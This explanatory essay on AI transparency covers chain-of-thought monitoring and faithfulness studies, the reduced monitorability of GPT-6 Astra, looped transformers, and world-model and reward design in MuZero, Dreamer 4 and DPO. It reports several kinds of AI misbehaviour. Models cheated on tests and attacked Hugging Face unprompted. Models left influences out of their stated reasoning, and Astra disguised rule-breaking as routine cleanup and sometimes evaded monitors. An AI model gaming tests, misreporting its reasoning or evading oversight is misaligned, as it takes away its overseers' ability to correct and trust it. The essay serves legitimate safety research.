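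Developers use the text for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Models that cheated in tests have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" beforehand. They had little reason not to, since training rewarded only the final answer. The text has also helped after the fact. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having told them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*

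### Influences that models don't mention

A reward for correct answers doesn't encourage a model to hide its reasoning or to explain it truthfully. An honest account and a made-up justification earn the same reward if they lead to the same answer.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A when it sees the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. Some of their hints were innocent, while others said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7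 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39% of the time.

Other teams got very different rates for R1. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rate therefore depends heavily on the hints, so developers can't use any single figure to judge how far to trust a model's reasoning.

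Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation isn't false just because it fails to mention a hint, since no step-by-step explanation can include everything a network computes. That is a fair objection to calling the models dishonest, but it matters less when someone needs to know why a model recommended a medicine and the written reasoning omits the remark in the prompt that led to the recommendation.

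*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, by looking for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For instance, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

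People still often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its thinking. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret a model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### Clues that take work to use

The hints in Anthropic's tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. The argument from the fixed number of layers implies only that a model has to write when a hint is hard to use. METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

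METR first repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, with maths problems that have whole-number answers and that the models always failed without help. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of the harder ones, a note in a program's history gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if a model that had to solve it without any gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

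In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it had worked out the clue nor acknowledged using one. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. Suppose the clue is "the answer is 7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. The model gives a false source for the calculation, but readers can still see the calculation itself. By Anthropic's standard, models remained unreliable even on hard clues.

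The looser standard is often sufficient for monitoring. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model each problem with the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

That false-alarm rate would be a problem in ordinary use. If one session in 1,000 involved misbehaviour, then in 100,000 sessions a monitor with these rates would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones but also flag about 3,800 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 39 would be real. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms do little harm when the response takes few resources, such as having the model try again. False alarms matter much more if each one needs a person's attention.

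METR's experiment also relied on an unusual prompt designed to make the models use clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The prompt may have made the models more open about the clues, though the results held up when METR asked them to disguise their reasoning. Using a clue to a maths problem is also only a stand-in for planning something harmful.

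The main pattern holds across model families. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints with no mention of them in their written reasoning, but this was rare when the hints required calculation. Developers can therefore trust a monitor more when a harmful task requires long reasoning than when the model could do it in one step.

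### Measuring what a monitor can see

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how much their models' reasoning reveals, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They named several ways the reasoning could stop being informative. Heavy reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from readable English. Rewarding text that looks safe might teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, whatever it goes on to do. For that reason, the paper makes no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but companies would also be under pressure to make the text presentable.

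OpenAI published its measurements in December 2025, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. Its 13 evaluations cover 24 test environments. Some plant a hint, as Anthropic did. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model took, or ask the monitor to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests. OpenAI scores monitors by

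g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the cases it should flag and correctly clears 80% of the rest scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose slightly at first and then changed little. That was reassuring at the time, although OpenAI warned that much larger runs might reduce monitorability.

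Model size was a clearer problem, because a larger network does more computation for each token and so can do more without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI trained a series of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it cost more to run. OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax and says companies may have to pay it to deploy models safely. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

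OpenAI also found that follow-up questions can provide more information about a finished run with little extra compute. It asked the model questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and had the monitor read the new reasoning along with the original. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The new reasoning revealed more than the answers did.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

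In September 2026, less than a year after the reassuring results, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease substantial.

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was more often empty and left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared texts of equal length, the gap narrowed as the texts got longer, and in several tests it almost closed.

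Some differences remained. On one set of health questions, an opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. Its final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by breaking a rule, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the rule, while Astra often described the same trick as routine code cleanup. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment. A monitor that looks for admissions will find fewer of them from Astra, whatever the cause.

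OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models and, when told to evade monitoring, sometimes succeeds.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is encouraging but hard to interpret, since a monitor has less to flag when a model writes less.

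The decline probably has much to do with how much Astra can do without writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares it with GPT-5.5 on tests that allowed no written reasoning:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| Competitive programming | 54% | 79% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The researchers estimate that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. They had earlier predicted that this figure would pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is very rough. Astra got almost everything right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. On the short-answer tests, this adjustment alone lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to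 about 19 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was only about a minute and a half.

Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy in competition maths by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained nothing about the problem, so the model apparently used the extra tokens for computation that left no trace in the text.

Researchers have found plans for a single line of verse in language models' activations, and fifteen minutes of human work in maths is much more than that. Success on these tests varied enormously from one kind of task to another, so they don't show that Astra could do fifteen minutes' worth of human planning for a crime without writing anything. But a developer can no longer assume that a model needs written reasoning for a task just because the task would take a person several minutes.

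The argument about hard problems holds for now. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a difficult task requires inside text about something else, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers could work out that argument without a frontier model, but they need tests on the newest models to learn how many tasks it still covers. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

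### Reasoning without text

Developers could also remove the need for written reasoning by changing the network itself. In a looped transformer, a block of layers runs several times on the same token, and its output goes straight back in as input:

new activations = F(old activations)

where F is the same set of layers each time. The four-layer model from the earlier example could now pass 67 and 1,027 back to its own first layer and reach 4,099 during the third pass, having written neither. The Sokoban agent worked in a similar way, with its three ticks of computation before each move.

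Companies have strong reasons to build such models. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, because it leaves no text they can use to train their own models.

Astra uses loops in part of its network, according to Kahn, who credits the discovery to the technology publication The Information. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the method so that the model's reasoning stays readable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that monitoring might become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 joint paper, which warned that models reasoning in their activations might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

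Several critics told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the example it sets. Once one company saves money with a few loops, others may copy the method and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on a technically precise industry standard for monitorability.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the new architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. Loops may still have helped Astra do more without writing, as one would expect from how they work. Outsiders couldn't check this when Kahn's article appeared, because OpenAI had promised details of the architecture but not yet published them.

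Regulators could protect this view of a model's thinking by requiring companies to test monitorability before release. That requirement would cover both looped networks and models that learn to write less, whereas a ban on looped networks would miss the second group. OpenAI has made such testing easier by publishing data and code for many of its tests, along with results for several of its older models.

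If people can no longer use the text as evidence, they will have to read activations instead, which is much harder in a general-purpose model than it was in the Sokoban agent.

Further training may restore some of what has been lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that better predicts their final output. The training used no feedback from a monitor, so the models had no direct incentive to learn how to satisfy one. It made monitoring more effective for models whose reasoning had become too compressed or evasive to be useful. But researchers had deliberately created those models for the experiment, and nobody has shown that the method works on a strong agent whose reasoning became uninformative during ordinary training. It is also unclear whether the gains would last if a company wanted the reasoning to stay short.

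## Whether world model and reward need separate parts

Developers would like to be able to identify an AI system's goal and, if it is wrong, replace it without losing what the system has learned. This would be easiest if the system's world model, reward model and policy were separate parts. If one network combines all three, changing the goal may damage the system's knowledge or leave part of the old goal in place.

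The commenter under Sotala's post asked how much a system can do with world modelling alone, and how much reward and action add. For safety, we also need to know whether developers can separate these functions without hurting the system's performance, and whether separating them would make it safer. There is much better evidence about performance than about safety.

"Separate" can mean that two functions have their own parameters or that they learn from different signals. In DeepMind's MuZero, they have their own parameters but learn from the same signal, while in the company's later Dreamer 4, they share most of their parameters but learn from different signals. "World model" also has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together,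 and that recent systems blur the line between predicting and acting.

### Retargeting a search

The clearest version of the hope for a replaceable goal comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, argued that if people had very good tools for reading networks, they could "just retarget the search". The plan rests on two assumptions about advanced AI:

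- The AI has an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what its user intends.
- Training has given the AI a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach whatever goal it receives.

Developers would find the concept and the search process inside the AI, then make the concept the search's target. Suppose an AI that plans hospital shifts has learned to search for rosters that raise a satisfaction score. The developers would find where the search's target is set and replace the score with the AI's own concept of what the hospital's managers intend. The AI would keep all its knowledge of wards and staff.

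The main attraction is that developers would set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue. Wentworth wouldn't trust the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. Developers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training to keep a partly trained system with a bad goal from becoming dangerous.

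Both assumptions may be false. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that the concepts people care about may exist inside an AI but be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept of what a user intends might work for ordinary requests but give no clear answer in a situation the user never imagined.

The search process is even more doubtful. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic pointed out that an AI able to do 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans, only perhaps ten or a million. Most of its skill would then lie in which plans it generates, and a new way of ranking them might not change much. Another critic gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that relies on shortcuts for judging who is winning. These would be of little use if someone retargeted it to own as many pawns as possible.

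Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. Someone planning a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a rough guide, whatever the destination. People also use the same general abilities for very different tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. The first critic eventually accepted that a system could work this way, but still expected real systems to rely much more on habits specific to their training.

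The evidence from small networks is mixed. In 2023 Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly steer the network to other places by editing those channels. In the Sokoban agent, researchers found no separate goal to replace.

### MuZero's world model serves its reward

MuZero has the separate search process that Wentworth's plan needs, because its designers wrote the search by hand. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without knowing their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

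s_0 = h(observations)

(r_k, s_k) = g(s_(k−1), a_k)

(p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)

The representation function h turns the board or screen into an internal state (s_0). The dynamics function g takes a state and a possible action (a_k) and predicts the immediate reward (r_k) and the next internal state (s_k). From each state, the prediction function f estimates which actions look promising (p_k) and how much reward is still to come (v_k). Before each move in a board game, the search program uses these functions to run 800 simulations of future play.

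The three functions learn together. The training program runs the model five steps ahead from a point in a recorded game and adjusts all the parameters to reduce

error in reward + error in value + error in policy

added up over the steps, along with a penalty on large parameters. Nothing here rewards MuZero for predicting the next image or board position. Schrittwieser and colleagues left this out deliberately, so that the network wouldn't waste capacity on details irrelevant to its choices.

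This makes the world model depend on the reward even though it is a separate function. Suppose a driving game shows pedestrians who never affect the score. MuZero can ignore them without increasing its training error. If the developers later decided the agent must not hit pedestrians, they could write a new reward, but the world model might not represent where the pedestrians are.

A value-equivalent model predicts rewards correctly but need not match the environment in other ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such a model can be good enough for a chosen set of policies and value functions but fail as a general model of the environment. As the set grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. A developer who might want to change the goal later therefore has a reason to train the world model on more than one reward.

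*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well MuZero's model predicts the results of behaviour that differs from the behaviour that produced its training data. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the reward for that sequence. Even for the agent's own behaviour, errors grew as the model predicted further ahead.

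The team then removed the learned policy that normally suggests promising actions, so the search had to rely on the world model. In the pole task, this search worked to some extent but did far worse than a search with a perfect simulator. In the other two games, it failed completely. The learned policy normally hides this weakness by keeping the search close to actions that the model predicts well.

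He and colleagues tested new behaviour, not new rewards. But a new reward usually calls for new behaviour, so retargeting MuZero's search would probably fail in the same way. This supports the objection about Stockfish, since a separate search is of little use if all the predictions it relies on come from training on the old goal. When the goal was still to win at Go, however, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's model matched a perfect simulator even when the search ran about 100 times as long as in training.

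### Dreamer 4 learns the world first

Developers can avoid much of this dependence by training the world model before they introduce a reward. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never played the game during training.

In the first phase, the network learned to predict video. One part compressed each frame, and a transformer predicted the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Most of this learning didn't require records of the actions. When the team supplied them for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model's accuracy improved 85% to 100% as much as when it had them for every hour, depending on the measure.

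In the second phase, the team added a token that specifies the agent's current task, such as mining iron. Two small networks, called heads, read the transformer's output at this token. One learned to predict the human player's actions and the other to predict reward. The transformer kept learning to predict video.

In the third phase, the policy head practised inside the world model. The transformer generated imagined video, the policy head chose actions, the reward head scored the results, and a value head estimated future reward. The team updated only the policy and value heads, which left the transformer, and therefore the world model, unchanged.

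Hafner and colleagues took two further steps to keep the goal from distorting the predictions. They let the task token draw on information about the world, but kept the parts of the model that predict video from reading the task token. Otherwise, the model might have learned that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find one. They also trained the video predictions in the second phase on an ordinary sample of play. They left out the extra clips they had selected because the player succeeded, since training on those would have made the world model too optimistic.

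The separation is still incomplete. In the second phase, the reward and the imitation of human actions also changed the transformer that predicts the world. The final agent's goal isn't in a single place either. The agent acts through its policy head and doesn't use the reward head while playing, so replacing the reward head in a finished agent wouldn't change its behaviour until the policy was trained again. An inspector who found the reward head harmless would know what the developers had tried to teach, but the policy may have learned something different.

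Dreamer 4 shows that a largely separate world model can support good performance. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long Minecraft games, compared with 11% for an agent built on Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images with much more data and compute. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of 1,000 games, but no earlier agent had done so from recordings alone, and the task takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

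This also partly answers the commenter's question. The world model alone chooses no actions, but with a policy that only imitated people, it already did better than the Gemma agent. Practice in imagination improved it further, most of all on the hardest items. There is similar evidence from an earlier version, Dreamer 3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an experiment that prevented either reward signals or input-reconstruction signals from shaping the agent's internal representations. The agent relied mostly on the reconstruction signals.

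A separate world model has practical uses for safety. A robot could practise inside the model without breaking anything, and people can try tasks there to check it. When a person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's version of Minecraft, 14 worked correctly, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change. A policy that practises inside a world model can also learn to exploit the model's errors, so developers would still have to test the policy in the real world.

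### Asking one network for a high score

The commenter had worried that one giant decision transformer might be all that a very capable system needs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced this design, which has no separate world model, reward model or search. They recorded games as sequences

R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2, …

where s is the situation, a is the action, and R is the total reward from that moment to the end of the game. A transformer learned to predict each action from what came before it. To make it play well, the user starts the sequence with a high value of R. If the user asks for 10 points and the agent earns 3, the next request is for 7.

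The decision transformer learned only to predict actions. Chen and colleagues found that also training it to predict situations or returns didn't improve its performance. On simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is an expert's score, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for a leading conventional method. In another test, an agent had to pick up a key, cross an empty room and open a door, with no reward until the end. After learning from 10,000 games of random actions, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and the conventional method 13.3%. Imitating only the successful games worked just as well, at 95.1%, so the decision transformer may be close to selective imitation in this case.

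A system can therefore perform well without separate parts, at least on these tests. A user can even adjust how well it performs, since in several games its score closely followed the one requested. But the user can't change what counts as a good score, because the values of R in the training data were all calculated from the old reward. To give the system a different goal, a developer would have to recalculate those values and retrain it.

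The design can also hurt performance. Suppose one action always earns 5 points, while another earns 10 points 10% of the time and otherwise nothing. Only games with the risky action reach 10, so a decision transformer asked for 10 points will choose it, although it earns 1 point on average. A world model that predicted both outcomes would expose the mistake. For games that involve chance, Chen and colleagues suggest giving the network a distribution of returns.

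A second weakness is that the network may not learn to combine the good parts of different recorded games. If one game starts well and ends badly while another does the opposite, no record shows the high total reward that combining their good halves would earn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the design's central limitation and describes later versions that try to overcome it.

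Having no separate score may also be an advantage. Conventional methods learn to estimate future reward and then choose actions that maximise the estimate, which tends to favour actions whose reward is overestimated. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision transformer avoids this problem because it doesn't maximise a learned estimate. Safety researchers worry about the same problem when a policy is trained to score well on a flawed reward model, so a separate reward model can itself be a source of risk.

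### A reward inside a language model

Developers of language models have used both designs. In the usual form of RLHF, the language model learns to write answers that a separate reward model scores highly. To keep the language model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, training tries to maximise the average of

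r(x, y) − b × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r is the reward, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the answer, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its reward:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it depends only on the prompt.

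In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation around:

r(x, y) = b × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + b × ln Z(x)

The policy therefore defines a reward. The last term is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels out when their rewards are compared. The difference between the logarithms is enough to predict which answer people will prefer, so a developer can adjust the language model until these predictions match people's choices. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

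With b = 0.1, doubling an answer's probability adds 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, to its implied reward. If two answers had equal implied rewards before, the predicted share of people who prefer the first rises only from 50% to 51.7%. Raising that share to 73% takes a lead of one point in implied reward, so the first answer's probability has to grow about 22,000-fold relative to the second's. In a 200-token answer, raising each token's probability by only about 5% achieves this.

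Anyone who has both the trained and the reference model can calculate this implied reward. An inspector could use it to check whether training had favoured flattering answers over honest ones. But it measures only what training changed. If the reference model often gave a dangerous answer and the trained model gives it equally often, the logarithm is zero, so the implied reward doesn't reveal the danger. The term for the prompt also remains unknown, so an inspector can't compare implied rewards across different situations, and therefore can't tell whether the model would steer towards one situation to avoid another.

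The formula also doesn't show that the network contains a score for outcomes, because it assigns an implied reward to any pair of models that give every answer some probability, whatever process changed one into the other. The villain feature in GPT-4o is a better example of something inside a network that affects what the network pursues, but the feature represents a type of character and doesn't rate outcomes.

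With RLHF, developers can at least test the reward model on its own and correct it before they use it. The finished language model doesn't consult it, however, just as Dreamer 4 doesn't consult its reward head. Both RLHF and DPO also change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge of the world. The designs differ in how a developer would have to change the goal:

| System | What shaped its knowledge of the world | How to give it a new goal |
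|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Predicting reward, value and policy | Retrain most of the system on the new reward |
| Dreamer 4 | Mainly predicting video | Train a new reward head, then let the policy practise again |
| Decision transformer | Predicting actions | Recalculate the returns in the data and retrain |
| Language model with RLHF | Mainly predicting text | Train a new reward model, then the language model |
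| Language model with DPO | Mainly predicting text | Collect new preferences and train the language model |

A developer cannot give any of these systems an entirely new goal by replacing one part after training. A user can switch Dreamer 4 to another task or give a language model different instructions, but this works only because the systems learned to follow such directions during training.

### What a capable agent has to know

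A system built without a world model can still learn one, as the Sokoban agent did. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design or training.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of situations, where the agent can get from any situation to any other. The agent sees the whole situation and has at least two actions, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. Its goal is a sequence of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent must always act the same way in the same circumstances.

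Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability P. A researcher has the agent choose between a red button, which means it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in 50 pulls, and a blue button, which means it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent presses blue when k is 8 and red when k is 22, and switches at about 15. The researcher can estimate P from the agent's choices alone by dividing the switching point by 50.

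Repeating this for every situation and action gives a complete world model. The theorem guarantees that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The 50 pulls form a goal with 101 parts, one for the button and two for each pull. With n = 101 and P = 0.3, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and at most 0.092 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could. The longer the goals an agent can manage, the more accurate its knowledge has to be.

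Rare events are an important gap. If P is 0.001, the same perfect agent's error could be 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent could therefore be good at all these goals without knowing much about a rare accident, which may be what a safety team most wants to predict.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next situation. Even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. They then tested agents in an artificial environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. These agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the probability estimates were still good on average and improved as the agents achieved longer goals.

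*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, although the estimates are less accurate, and to agents that see only part of their situation. The extended version also requires competence at far fewer goals than the original.

The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that the information is stored in a removable part. It is even less informative about reward, because the researcher supplies the goal each time. Richens and colleagues compare three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and can identify the reward fully only when given the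 best policies for several environments. Their own method infers a world model from a policy and the goals the agent received. In general, an agent's behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both its world model and its goal.

The most promising use for safety is to extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. This might help where the agent understands its environment better than its supervisors do. But the method needs a list of all possible situations and an enormous number of questions, so Richens and colleagues call for versions that work at larger scale. The method also assumes that the agent tries to reach every goal it receives. An agent that deliberately failed at some goals would give misleading answers.

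### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose building a world model without an agent. Their system, Scientist AI, would have two parts: a world model that produces theories to explain data, and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. It would state how likely an answer is, and training would not reward it for pleasing people or changing the world.

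A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. It would average over all the theories that fit the data, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm according to that theory)

Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% risk of harm, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 20% risk. The probability-weighted average risk is about 2.1%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, even though it is almost harmless under the most likely theory. This works only if the system includes the second theory and gives it a sensible weight.

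The theorem about world models doesn't rule out such a system. It shows that a system capable of pursuing goals well must know how the world works, but not that a system with this knowledge must pursue goals. MuZero's example also favours the proposal, because training a world model without a reward doesn't push it to ignore everything the reward leaves out.

One objection is that a predictor may acquire goals anyway. A large network might learn to plan because planning helps it predict what people will do, and the plans could then start to influence its answers. Predictions can also change what they predict. If a system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system trained on such outcomes could learn that influential forecasts score well. Developers could reduce this incentive by training the system only on events its answers could not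 have affected, but they would still have to check what the network had learned.

A more immediate objection is that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent. They can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The decision transformer, for example, only predicts the next action in a record of a game. But if the record begins with a high score and a program carries out the predicted actions, the system becomes an agent trying to reach that score. Dreamer 4 became an agent when its developers added small heads to a model that predicted video.

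### Who gets to choose the goal

How easily a goal can be added to a model matters when developers decide whether to release it. A company that keeps a separate world model on its own servers can correct a bad reward and retrain the policy without retraining the world model. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone can add a harmful reward just as easily. A system that mixes the two, like MuZero, would be harder to repair and also harder to misuse for a new purpose.

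A company could respond by separating the parts and restricting access to the world model. It could also train the policy for the approved task and release only the policy. But the theorem implies that if the policy is capable enough at many goals, anyone who can query it freely could recover much of the world model from it.

A regulator could reasonably ask to see a separate reward model, because it is useful evidence of what the developers intended. But it isn't evidence of what the finished system pursues. For example, inspecting the reward would not have revealed the Sokoban agent's preference among routes. Inspectors have to test the policy as well, especially in situations where the intended reward and a plausible substitute would lead to different actions.

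These insights came mostly from capabilities research on games and from mathematics, and none needed a frontier model. Researchers built MuZero and the decision transformer to improve performance, but together the two systems show that a developer can't tell what is safe to change from the presence of a separate search or the absence of a reward model alone. Dreamer 4 is the best evidence so far that developers can teach a system most of what it learns about the world before giving it a goal, but it has about 2 billion parameters and plays one game. Nobody yet knows whether this separation would work in a general-purpose agent whose training mixes text, tools and rewards from the start.

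## Whether these insights required more capable models

Most of the results on data, planning, transparency and reward came from models well below the frontier. All of these results still relied on networks from earlier capabilities research, so faster capabilities research might have produced them sooner. Sotala argued in the 2022 post that faster capabilities research would also give safety researchers more time to use what they learned.

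### Sotala's case for starting early

The argument has three premises:

- To do alignment research, people need to understand how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, will function. They don't understand this yet.
- Capabilities research supplies that understanding.
- Capabilities research goes more slowly now than it would in a future with faster computers and better neuroscience. Starting now therefore leaves more time between the first insights and AGI itself.

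Sotala had come to believe the first premise while working on AI strategy. Every paper rested on assumptions about what AGI would look like, and if one was wrong, the whole paper might be meaningless. Sotala eventually decided it was too early to do useful work of this kind and left the field.

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts part of this premise, agreeing that some safety work has to wait because nobody can check AGI's source code for bugs before someone has written it. But he also points to long lists of open problems that researchers can already work on, including a list of 200 projects in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A commenter on the post argued that if machine learning had stopped at its 2007 level for 50 years, alignment research would eventually have run out of things to do, but that in 2023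 it was still very far from that point. The premise is therefore plausible for some safety work but false for much of it.

### Building a system without understanding it

John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting an AI's search, agreed in the thread that alignment requires understanding AGI, but objected that most capabilities work isn't even aimed at understanding it. People can make a model better without knowing what happens inside it.

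One reply was that this kind of experimentation is a necessary first stage, because researchers could not have studied the insides of the image-recognition networks InceptionV1 and CLIP before anyone had built them. The reply included a prediction that researchers would turn to theory once trial and error stopped producing interesting results. Trial and error has kept producing them, so nobody has been able to test this prediction.

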